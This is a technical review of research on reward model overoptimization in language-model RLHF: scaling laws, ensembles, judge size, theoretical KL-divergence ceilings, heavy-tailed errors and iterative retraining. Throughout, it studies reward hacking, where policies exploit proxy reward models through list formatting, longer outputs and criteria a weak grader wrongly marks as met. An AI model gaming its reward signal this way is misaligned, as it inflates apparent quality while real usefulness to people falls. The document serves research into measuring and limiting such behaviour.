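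OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence, the number Gao and colleagues later used for their advance prediction. OpenAI also warned in the post that "not all nats are equal", because best-of-n achieves more than reinforcement learning at a small divergence.

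The two publications came out one day apart, so neither is likely to have prompted the other. Both teams also built on work by Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 had published the best-of-n formula and seen quality fall under heavy optimization. Anthropic's paper anticipated the use of d and the nearly straight proxy curve, and it proposed the weekly retraining that the k-round formula is meant to describe. The fall in gold reward, the comparison between methods and the idea of measuring both against KL divergence came from OpenAI's own earlier work. "Foreshadowed" is fair for the results that Anthropic's paper anticipated, but it gives Anthropic too much credit for the others.

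### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO, IPO and SLiC, three related methods that have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, with seven settings for how far each model could move from its starting point. In place of gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset.

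Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the policies were freer to change, they often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula, and Gao and colleagues had already used that shape for best-of-n. These results support using d as the horizontal axis, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula over the simpler quadratic in d.

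The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. By contrast, gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments peaked at almost the same divergence for both policy sizes. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the policy is also an implicit reward model. Using a larger model enlarges both at once, as in Anthropic's second scan, so the DPO experiment can't show whether the size of the policy or of the reward model matters.

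## Larger reward models since 2022

The claim that larger preference models are more robust can mean that they match people's choices more often on held-out comparisons, that they keep matching those choices for longer while a policy optimizes against them, or that they produce a better policy in a given number of training steps. Gao and colleagues' simulation supported the second claim, but in later experiments, some reward models did well on one of these measures and badly on another.

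### Ensembles and shared errors

Larger reward models are expensive because they start from larger pretrained models, so some researchers combined several small reward models instead. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' simulation with open models and trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. To imitate human labelers, they also ran versions with a quarter of the training labels wrong.

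With best-of-n sampling, gold reward did not fall under either rule, even at n = 12,500. With PPO, the ensembles also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent a fall. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy worse. The gains from ensembles added to those from larger reward models and more data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. For each task, the team fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size. One of the tasks used the base tranche of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

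The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when the team used one of them to pick the best of n responses, reward models from the same pretraining run as that model gave the chosen responses much higher scores than models from other runs did. This difference did not disappear at the larger sizes.

Ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles from a single run. In one summarization test, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked summaries that beat those of the starting policy 85 percent of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run reached 87 percent, and one from five runs reached 90 percent.

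Even separate pretraining did not remove errors that came from the comparisons. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the five-run ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and summaries doubled in length. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved more generally that as an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel, but the policy converges on whatever bias the members share.

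Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's split-half check may understate how much the policy exploited its reward model, because the check's two preference models shared their pretraining. Any check may have this problem if the reward model that scores the policy shares its pretraining with the one the policy was trained against.

A test preference model with its own pretraining would make the check stricter, but it could still miss a fault like the lists if it learned from the same workers' choices. Eisenstein and colleagues also used two models to judge their policies, a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same comparisons as the reward models and PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2's judgments showed more decline at high KL divergence.

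Combining reward models can also produce a worse policy than using one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, rewarded a policy with the lower of the scores given by two reward models from different families. Independent judges preferred its responses to those of the starting policy 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a policy trained against one reward model.

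### Which judgments improve with size

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, is the largest study of size and accuracy. The team trained preference models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using readers' votes as labels. They measured the loss on other people's test sets, which they sorted into three groups.

| Kind of judgment | Example | Effect of size and data |
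|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a fluent answer with a planted error | Loss fell steadily with more data at every size |
| Objective | Picking the correct solution to a mathematics problem | The 72B model improved on every test, the 7B model on a few, the 1.5B model on none |
| Subjective | Predicting which chatbot answer a user preferred | No improvement with more data, and little difference between 7B and 72B |

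The subjective tests are the closest match to the kind of data Anthropic used, in which crowdworkers chose between helpful answers. The team suspected that style was hiding some of the improvement on these tests. Larger models, and models trained on more pairs, relied less on length and formatting, while many of the test labels favored both. After the team adjusted statistically for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests.

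This is encouraging for robustness because length is one of the easiest features for a policy to exploit, but the models' choices still tracked length more closely than the voters' did.

The team also fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the StackExchange training. Subtracting the smaller model's score from the larger one's gives the benefit of a tenfold increase in size:

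| Test | Gain from 7B to 72B without StackExchange training | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences between chatbots | 1.4 to 2.0 points | 1.8 to 3.1 points |
| General knowledge | 6.7 to 11.1 points | 8.4 to 9.0 points |
| Mathematics | −1.1 to 1.0 points | 2.9 to 5.5 points |

If its logarithms are taken as natural, Anthropic's 2022 formula predicts 1.6 points for this increase in size, close to the first figure in the table. In mathematics, the larger model had a clear advantage only after training on the additional pairs.

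Data can also matter more than size. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. Their own best reward models scored 72.8 at 8 billion parameters and 76.1 at 70 billion. The top score, 84.1, went to another 8-billion-parameter model, from the Skywork project, which had focused on curating preference data. Both 8-billion-parameter models were built on Llama 3.1, so the 11.3-point gap between them came from differences in data and training method. That gap was more than three times the 3.3-point gap between the two sizes.

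### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the responses chosen in best-of-16 sampling was 0.87. The relation was much weaker for PPO. Among 17 reward models, the lowest-scoring ones produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 50 to 69 produced policies of about equal quality. Some high scorers failed badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had trained on different prompts. An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between the top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of RLHF.

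*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between their scores. For a single prompt, and leaving out any KL penalty, the gradient that updates the policy is

gradient = average of (r(y) − r̄) × ∇ ln π(y) over responses y drawn from π

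where r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. Each response becomes more or less likely according to how far its score is from r̄. If every response the policy is likely to write gets nearly the same score, all the terms are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient can be no longer than the standard deviation of the scores times a factor that depends only on the policy.

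If one reward model scores three responses 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, both models rank the responses identically, but the second produces a gradient a fortieth as large.

The paper proves that the higher derivatives also shrink, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of eight doubles this lower bound. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

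In the experiments, the team first put every reward model on a common scale, so multiplying all the scores by a constant would not fix the problem. Low variance then meant that a reward model used most of its range on responses the policy rarely wrote. This also explains why a reward model can suit one policy and not another.

The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on reward models with different accuracies and variances. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the true reward. The team made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which left a variance of 0.11. The ordinary proxy reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

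The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to separate variance from accuracy.

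Accuracy mattered more as training continued. True reward leveled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. The more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. Variance therefore mainly affects how fast a policy improves, while accuracy mainly affects how far it can improve before it starts exploiting the reward model's errors. In best-of-n sampling only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling.

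It is unclear whether larger reward models tend to have higher or lower variance. Coste and colleagues had to double the number of PPO steps for their largest reward models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, because the policy improved more slowly. The slower improvement is consistent with low variance, but it is a single observation.

### Optimizing against larger judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most direct recent test of reward model size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models are generative judges, which take two stories and write a verdict on which is better. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had itself been trained on votes on Reddit stories. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each judge by online DPO, in which the judge compares new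 pairs of the policy's stories, and used the gold judge to rate the results.

Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. With judges that gave only a verdict, the policy's peak rating was 1,488 Elo for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 for 8 billion and 1,719 for 14 billion. In a fit across all the runs with such judges, each doubling of judge size added 136 Elo points, equivalent to winning 69 percent of comparisons.

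Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories, at every size, than judges that did not. But in seven of eight matched settings, they trained policies with lower peak ratings. In one series, the best policy came from a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy, even though a later version of the same judge reached 82.3 percent. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

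The experiment is better evidence of how useful large judges are than of how long they resist exploitation. The six best runs all peaked in the last 40 of about 460 steps, so most of them may have stopped before overoptimization set in.

The gold judge and the smaller judges it was checking were also all Qwen3 models, and the smaller ones had learned from its verdicts. In one of the highly rated policies, 94 percent of the stories opened with the same line. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. The benefit of larger judges could come partly from their greater similarity to the gold judge, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

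A larger policy does not make up for a weak judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions. A small model, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of reference judges rated the larger policies' answers as better. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly marked as met, and that share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

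### What more and fresher comparisons added

Wang, Du and colleagues kept their reward models at 1 to 2 billion parameters and varied the amount of training data. They measured how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. With best-of-64 sampling, this share was 42 percent for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25 percent for 20,000 and 17 percent for 80,000. This share hardly depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family. Reward models scored their own family's responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but policies could not exploit this bias further.

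Much the same group then tested better-trained reward models partway through reinforcement learning. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched a policy from a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons to one trained on 20,000 or 80,000. After every switch, gold reward rose and the gap between it and the proxy reward narrowed, with the largest changes at 80,000 comparisons. Length and formatting still kept increasing, so the additional comparisons improved the reward model but did not remove its best-known biases.

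*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* compared proxy reward models of the same size that differed only in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. Using only these fresh comparisons, rather than none, raised accuracy on the policy's own responses from 59 to 66 percent and doubled the variance of the scores. A larger reward model can't be assumed to have the same effect. The change also lowered accuracy on other models' responses from 76 to 63 percent, but a mixture with half the prompts from each source avoided almost all of that loss and kept most of the gain.

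Larger reward models have been more accurate, especially on questions with a right answer, and in simulations they have produced better policies. No experiment with human judges and a fixed policy has yet tested whether larger reward models also delay overoptimization at the scale of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter preference model. Among reward models of the same size, the demonstrated gains in judging the current policy's responses have come from training on comparisons of those responses.

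## Why reward follows the square root, and when it does not

Anthropic's argument for why reward rises linearly with the square root of KL divergence assumes small changes to the policy, so it doesn't hold for policies tens of nats from their starting point. A later argument, which covers changes of any size, gives an upper limit on reward gain that rises with the square root of the divergence, as long as very high scores are rare enough among the initial policy's responses.

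### A ceiling set by the initial policy's scores

"Rare enough" has an exact meaning here. Take the initial policy's responses to one prompt and call their average score r₀. The scores are sub-Gaussian with scale s if, for every number t,

average of e^(t(r − r₀)) under π₀ ≤ e^(t²s²/2)

The two sides are equal for a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so the condition roughly means that the scores have tails no heavier than that distribution's. Scores with a fixed minimum and maximum always meet the condition, with s at most half the difference between the maximum and minimum.

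The proof needs one inequality, which holds for any function f of the response:

average of f under π ≤ D_KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln(average of e^f under π₀)

Multiplying each probability π₀(y) by e^f(y) and rescaling the results to add up to one gives a new distribution, q. The right side of the inequality minus the left side equals D_KL(π ‖ q), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality holds.

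Now let f be t(r − r₀) for some positive t. The left side becomes t times the gain in reward, and the last term on the right is at most t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain in reward ≤ D_KL/t + ts²/2

This is true for every positive t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2D_KL)/s. Substituting it gives

gain in reward ≤ s√(2D_KL) = √2 × s × d

The ceiling is a straight line when plotted against d. Mroueh proved this bound for language-model policies in 2024, using a standard result from probability theory. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to Russo and Zou's 2016 work on selection bias in data analysis. If s is the same for every prompt, the bound also holds for the average gain and average divergence over many prompts, because an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

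Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, which puts the ceiling at 3.44s. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 responses scores 3.24s above the average, or 94 percent of the ceiling. For normal scores, multiplying each response's probability by e^(r/λ) for some positive λ and rescaling gives a policy that reaches the ceiling exactly. This shifts the distribution of scores upwards without changing its spread.

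The proof does not require the change to be small, so the ceiling of 7.7s at 30 nats is as valid as the ceiling at a tenth of a nat. But the proof makes an assumption about the initial policy's scores that is hard to check at large divergences. A normal distribution produces a value at least 7.7 standard deviations above average about once in 200 trillion draws, so nobody can find out by sampling whether a reward model's scores still follow the pattern that far above average.

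When scores are normally distributed and the change in probabilities correlates perfectly with them, the small-change formula has the same slope as the ceiling. For other distributions, the ceiling can be much steeper than the start of the curve. In the earlier example, where the good response starts at 1 percent, reward at first rises by 0.14 per unit of d while the ceiling rises by 0.46, because the standard deviation of the scores is 0.10 but s is 0.33. The curve bends upwards and touches the ceiling when the good response reaches 99 percent.

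### The verdict on the upper-bound conjecture

Bai and colleagues guessed that their square-root relation might be an upper bound, and they were right about its shape. If the initial policy's scores are sub-Gaussian, no algorithm can increase reward by more than a limit proportional to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh points out that the only way to raise this limit is to start from a policy whose scores have a different distribution.

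The ceiling's slope depends only on the initial policy and the reward model, but the slope of a line fitted to a training run also depends on the algorithm, so that line is not a bound. Best-of-n sampling, for example, rises above a line fitted to a PPO run because it gains more reward than PPO at the same divergence.

The theorem also doesn't explain why a PPO policy's reward should follow a straight line below the ceiling. One possibility is that a steady share of the policy's divergence goes into raising its scores. The KL divergence between two policies is the sum of two parts, one for changes in how often each score occurs and one for changes in which responses occur at a given score. Only the first part affects the average reward. A policy that starts using a particular phrase more often, for example, may move several nats without scoring any higher. If the share that went into changing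 scores were always a quarter, reward could still be proportional to d, with half the ceiling's slope. That share may well vary during training, and none of these studies measured it.

Narrowing the spread of scores also adds to the KL divergence. If a policy raises the average of normally distributed scores and shrinks their standard deviation to a tenth, the shrinking alone accounts for 1.8 nats. At a total divergence of 5.9 nats, that lowers the largest possible gain from 3.44s to 2.87s. Mroueh proved more general limits that depend on the trained policy's scores and can be tighter than the square-root ceiling.

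The same ceiling applies to gold reward when gold scores are sub-Gaussian. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives limits on true reward for a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked.

This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula close to the starting point. They scaled gold scores to a variance of one, so if the scores are roughly normal, gold reward can't exceed 1.41d. With the illustrative values a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the formula exceeds that limit whenever d is below about 0.017. With the same values, their estimate for repeated rounds also exceeds it once there are more than about 59 rounds per unit of d.

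Mroueh also tries to explain why gold reward falls, by assuming that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence. The ceiling on gold reward is then the square-root term minus a multiple of a divergence, which is close to the shape Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. But the decline follows from the assumption, and the theory does not explain why reward models should behave that way.

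### Scores with heavier tails

Reward can grow faster than d if very high scores are more common than in a normal distribution. With exponentially distributed scores, best-of-1,000 sampling gains 6.5 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for normally distributed scores. Multiplying n by eight then adds about 2.1 units of reward and 2.1 nats of divergence, so reward is nearly linear in the KL divergence. For such scores, Mroueh proved a ceiling with an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

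With even heavier tails, limiting the KL divergence does not limit the average score. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the initial policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

The proof constructs such policies by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1.

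| Threshold | Initial chance of exceeding it | New chance | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

A normal distribution with the same standard deviation would need about 150 nats for that gain. As the threshold rises further, the divergence falls towards zero without reducing the gain.

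This matters most when the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of a sub-Gaussian true reward and a heavy-tailed error. The square-root ceiling still applies to the true reward, so at 0.0003 nats it can rise by at most 0.024 times its own scale, while the proxy gains 15 units. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this because the penalty is almost zero at such a small divergence.

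The proof shows that these policies exist, but training may never produce them. A policy learns from responses it has sampled, and it is very unlikely to sample one that occurs once in a billion billion attempts. According to the paper, training dynamics will probably decide the outcome, and the danger is greater when a team caps the divergence or, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a target.

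Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so at least one of these conditions must have failed, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests it was independence.

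A footnote in the paper describes how this can happen. Let true quality follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet nearly all the highest proxy scores belong to mediocre responses with large errors, because an excellent response has no error to help it. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields responses with a true quality of about 1 and no better. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but among the mediocre responses the best ones need the smallest errors to reach a high score.)

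To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, the team examined two open ones, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha.

| Reward model | Text it scored | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | Random tokens | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of random tokens | Heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal, with a longer lower tail |

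The Llama passages are the most relevant test, because no one starts RLHF from a policy that writes random tokens.

Sampling can't reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text. Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average score. The search found nothing resembling the constructed policies, though a stronger search might. The results are reassuring about these two models, but both are small by current standards. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

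### The exact limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple replaced the ceiling with an exact formula in December 2026. They started from the policy that maximizes average reward minus λ times the KL divergence. This optimal policy has a known form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward of each response:

r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z

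Now average this over the optimal policy's responses, then over the initial policy's, and subtract. The terms with Z cancel, which leaves

gain in reward = λ × [D_KL(π ‖ π₀) + D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. In the earlier two-response example, moving the good response from 50 to 90 percent is optimal when λ = 0.455. The two divergences are 0.368 and 0.511 nats, and 0.455 times their sum is 0.4, which matches the gain in the table.

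If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, both divergences equal s²/(2λ²). The gain is s²/λ, which equals s√(2D_KL), so the square-root law holds exactly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues present the identity as an improvement on the square root, and it does need no assumption about tails. But the identity alone doesn't show how reward grows with KL divergence, because λ and the reverse divergence both change as the policy moves. Calculating that growth still requires the distribution of scores. The identity also holds only for the optimal policy, while the square-root ceiling holds for every policy, including one that PPO has trained badly.

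Researchers can estimate the limit before any training. They sample responses from the initial policy, score them and give each one a weight proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is its score. The weighted average score minus the ordinary average estimates the largest possible gain at the KL divergence for that λ, which they can calculate from the same weights. Repeating this for different values of λ traces the whole curve. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough to estimate most of the curve.

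The team compared this limit with the reward gains from best-of-n, PPO, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. One task was to make Zephyr-7B respond safely to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and the other was to summarize Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the range of KL divergence for which the team had estimated the limit.

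| Method | Safety, up to 9.1 nats | Summarization, up to 8.0 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.69 | 0.218 |

These are the best results from many training settings, yet GRPO reached only about three quarters of the limit on each task, and PPO reached only 55 percent of it on summarization. That PPO figure comes from a run the team considered too noisy for its main comparison. DPO is at a disadvantage here because it never uses the reward model that supplies the scores.

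Best-of-n's near-perfect result at the top of the range partly reflects how the team estimated the limit. They used 10,000 samples per prompt, so the estimate can't show a divergence above ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Near that value, the estimated optimal policy picks the best of the 10,000 samples, which is what best-of-10,000 does. The comparison is more informative at smaller divergences, where best-of-n also stayed on or near the curve. This is expected if scores are normally distributed, since best-of-n then reaches 91 percent of the ceiling at n = 2 and 94 percent at n = 1,000.

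The team doesn't know why the training methods do worse than best-of-n. It suggests that these methods may use fewer samples per prompt, or that the reward scores may need recalibrating. A trained policy must also use one set of weights for every prompt, while best-of-n picks a response separately for each prompt.

Weakening the penalty also magnifies a reward model's mistakes. If the proxy overrates a response by one unit, the odds of that response under the optimal policy are e^(1/λ) times what they would be with correct scores. That factor is about 7 for λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the resulting loss of gold reward, but using it requires the gold scores.

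### Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

DAPO, the reasoning system without a KL penalty, rewards correct answers to mathematics problems, so its reward has a fixed minimum and maximum. The square-root ceiling applies to such rewards but is informative only below 2 nats. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, s is at most one half and the gain is at most √(D_KL/2), which reaches 1, the largest possible gain, at 2 nats.

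A model that initially solves a problem with probability p needs a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from its initial policy to solve it every time. That is 0.7 nats if it starts at 50 percent and 4.6 nats if it starts at 1 percent. Accuracy on a set of problems averages over many different starting probabilities, so there is no general reason to expect it to be linear in d.

No published study appears to have tested the square-root relation in reasoning runs without a KL penalty. The Apple experiments included GRPO, which is common in reasoning training, but they used learned reward models and a KL penalty.

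### The amount of comparison data

The limits so far take the reward model as given. A policy can approach the ceiling for proxy reward and still gain little true reward if the proxy learned from too few comparisons. Aouad and colleagues at MIT combined the two constraints in September 2026. They proved that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{D_KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt.

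The part with D_KL follows from the same proof as before, and the part with M comes from counting the responses compared. In the team's model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, so a comparison gives information only about the two responses in it. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. A policy can do no better than choose the best of these, and the largest of N normally distributed values averages at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

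To show that the limit has the right form, the team constructed a dataset that compares every pair among √(2M) responses. This takes at most M comparisons and gives the full ranking, so a policy can pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. For large M and KL divergence, the policy's reward is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The same form holds when the labels are noisy.

Beyond a KL divergence of ln(1 + 2pM) nats, more optimization can't raise the theorem's upper limit on true reward. For the 140,000 comparisons in Anthropic's static dataset, that point is 12.5 nats if p = 1, and less for smaller p. Anthropic's policies could go much further. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it allows true reward to level off beyond this point and doesn't explain why true reward should fall.

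The calculation does not give a safe limit for real training, because real reward models generalize. They can learn that accurate answers are better than inaccurate ones and apply this to responses nobody has compared. In the theoretical model, comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include. The parameter p lets comparisons help with several prompts, but only when the same response suits more than one.

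The team trained the proxies on comparisons from at most 1,000 prompts and tested them with best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, so the experiments depended entirely on generalization. Taken literally, the theorem would predict almost no gain on the new prompts, because the proxies had no comparisons of those responses. The close fit between peak gold reward and √(ln M) is therefore an empirical pattern that the theory suggests but does not explain.

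For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M). From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ln M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two curves look similar over that range. Each fit also had a free starting value, which the theory doesn't provide. But with the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M).

Label noise weakened the fits. When the team drew labels at random, with probabilities set by the gap in gold scores, about a third of the labels changed, and √(ln M) explained 95 to 96 percent of the variation for the two smaller proxies. The team also found the same pattern without best-of-n, when it reweighted the responses to each test prompt by e^(r/λ), as an ideal form of KL-penalized reinforcement learning would.

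The gold scores were not normally distributed. For the four prompts that the team examined, the scores had a longer lower tail than upper tail, like Starling's scores for Llama's text. Very high scores are rarer in such a distribution than in a normal one, which would tend to make reward level off sooner than the square-root law predicts.

The proof also assumes that whoever collects the data chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Anthropic's weekly retraining broke this condition, because each week's policies had learned from earlier comparisons which responses to write. Choosing pairs based on earlier results can be much more efficient. With noise-free labels, a knockout tournament needs 300,000 comparisons to find the best of 300,001 responses, which would be about 4.6 standard deviations above average. The same number of comparisons is only enough to compare every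 pair among about 775 responses, the best of which would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average.

A tournament can't beat the theorem's limit by choosing pairs cleverly, because 300,000 comparisons involve at most 600,000 responses. Retraining might do better because a new policy can write responses that the initial policy would almost never produce. The theoretical model leaves this out because it assumes that finding a good response doesn't help locate better ones. Aouad and colleagues left for future work the case where comparisons are chosen based on earlier results.

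## Repeated retraining since 2022

Bai and colleagues showed that people preferred policies trained partly on fresh comparisons, but their experiment couldn't show whether repeating the cycle every week was necessary. For the next three years, most of the evidence came from projects that adopted the procedure without testing it against alternatives. The first controlled study appeared in 2025. In 2026 researchers turned to how retraining can go wrong and to reward models that keep changing while the policy trains.

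### Weekly batches at Meta

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger version of Anthropic's loop. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic, in weekly batches. As the batches arrived, Meta trained better reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Each version started again from the same base model, much as Anthropic's policies had.

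For most of these versions, up to V4, the team drew several responses to each prompt from the latest model, kept the one with the highest reward-model score and fine-tuned on it. They added PPO on top of this only after V4.

Meta collected new comparisons for much the same reason as Anthropic. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when a new policy writes responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the team gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round. Meta's description of the method cites earlier research for this decline but gives no figures.

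Meta's final helpfulness reward model offers some indirect evidence. It agreed with annotators on 72.0 percent of Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons but only 63.2 percent of Meta's, which Meta had held out from every batch. Anthropic had seen a similar drop from its oldest comparisons to its newest. Close pairs accounted for much of the difficulty. Accuracy was 80.7 percent when Meta's annotators had called one response significantly better and 54.7 percent when they had seen hardly any difference. But the two companies' annotators also followed different instructions, and Meta's conversations were longer, so the gap between the two datasets doesn't measure the effect of a newer policy.

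Training on only the latest responses caused a different problem. V3 was trained only on samples from V2, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, the team added the best samples from all earlier versions. They reported considerable improvements but gave no numbers.

To check for overoptimization, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores had not diverged. The team suggested that repeated updates might be the reason, but it had no run without updates to compare against.

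The final model's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. GPT-4 preferred it more than 60 percent of the time, and Meta's own reward models preferred it even more often. Human evaluators preferred the 70-billion-parameter version on 36 percent of prompts, preferred ChatGPT on 32.5 percent and called the rest ties. The prompts differed between tests, so the choice of judge may explain only part of the difference. Still, the lead was largest with the reward models and smallest with humans, as one would expect if the model had learned some of the reward models' errors.

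Llama 2 showed that weekly retraining was practical with more than a million human comparisons. It didn't show how much the weekly schedule contributed, because each new batch gave the reward models both more data and newer data.

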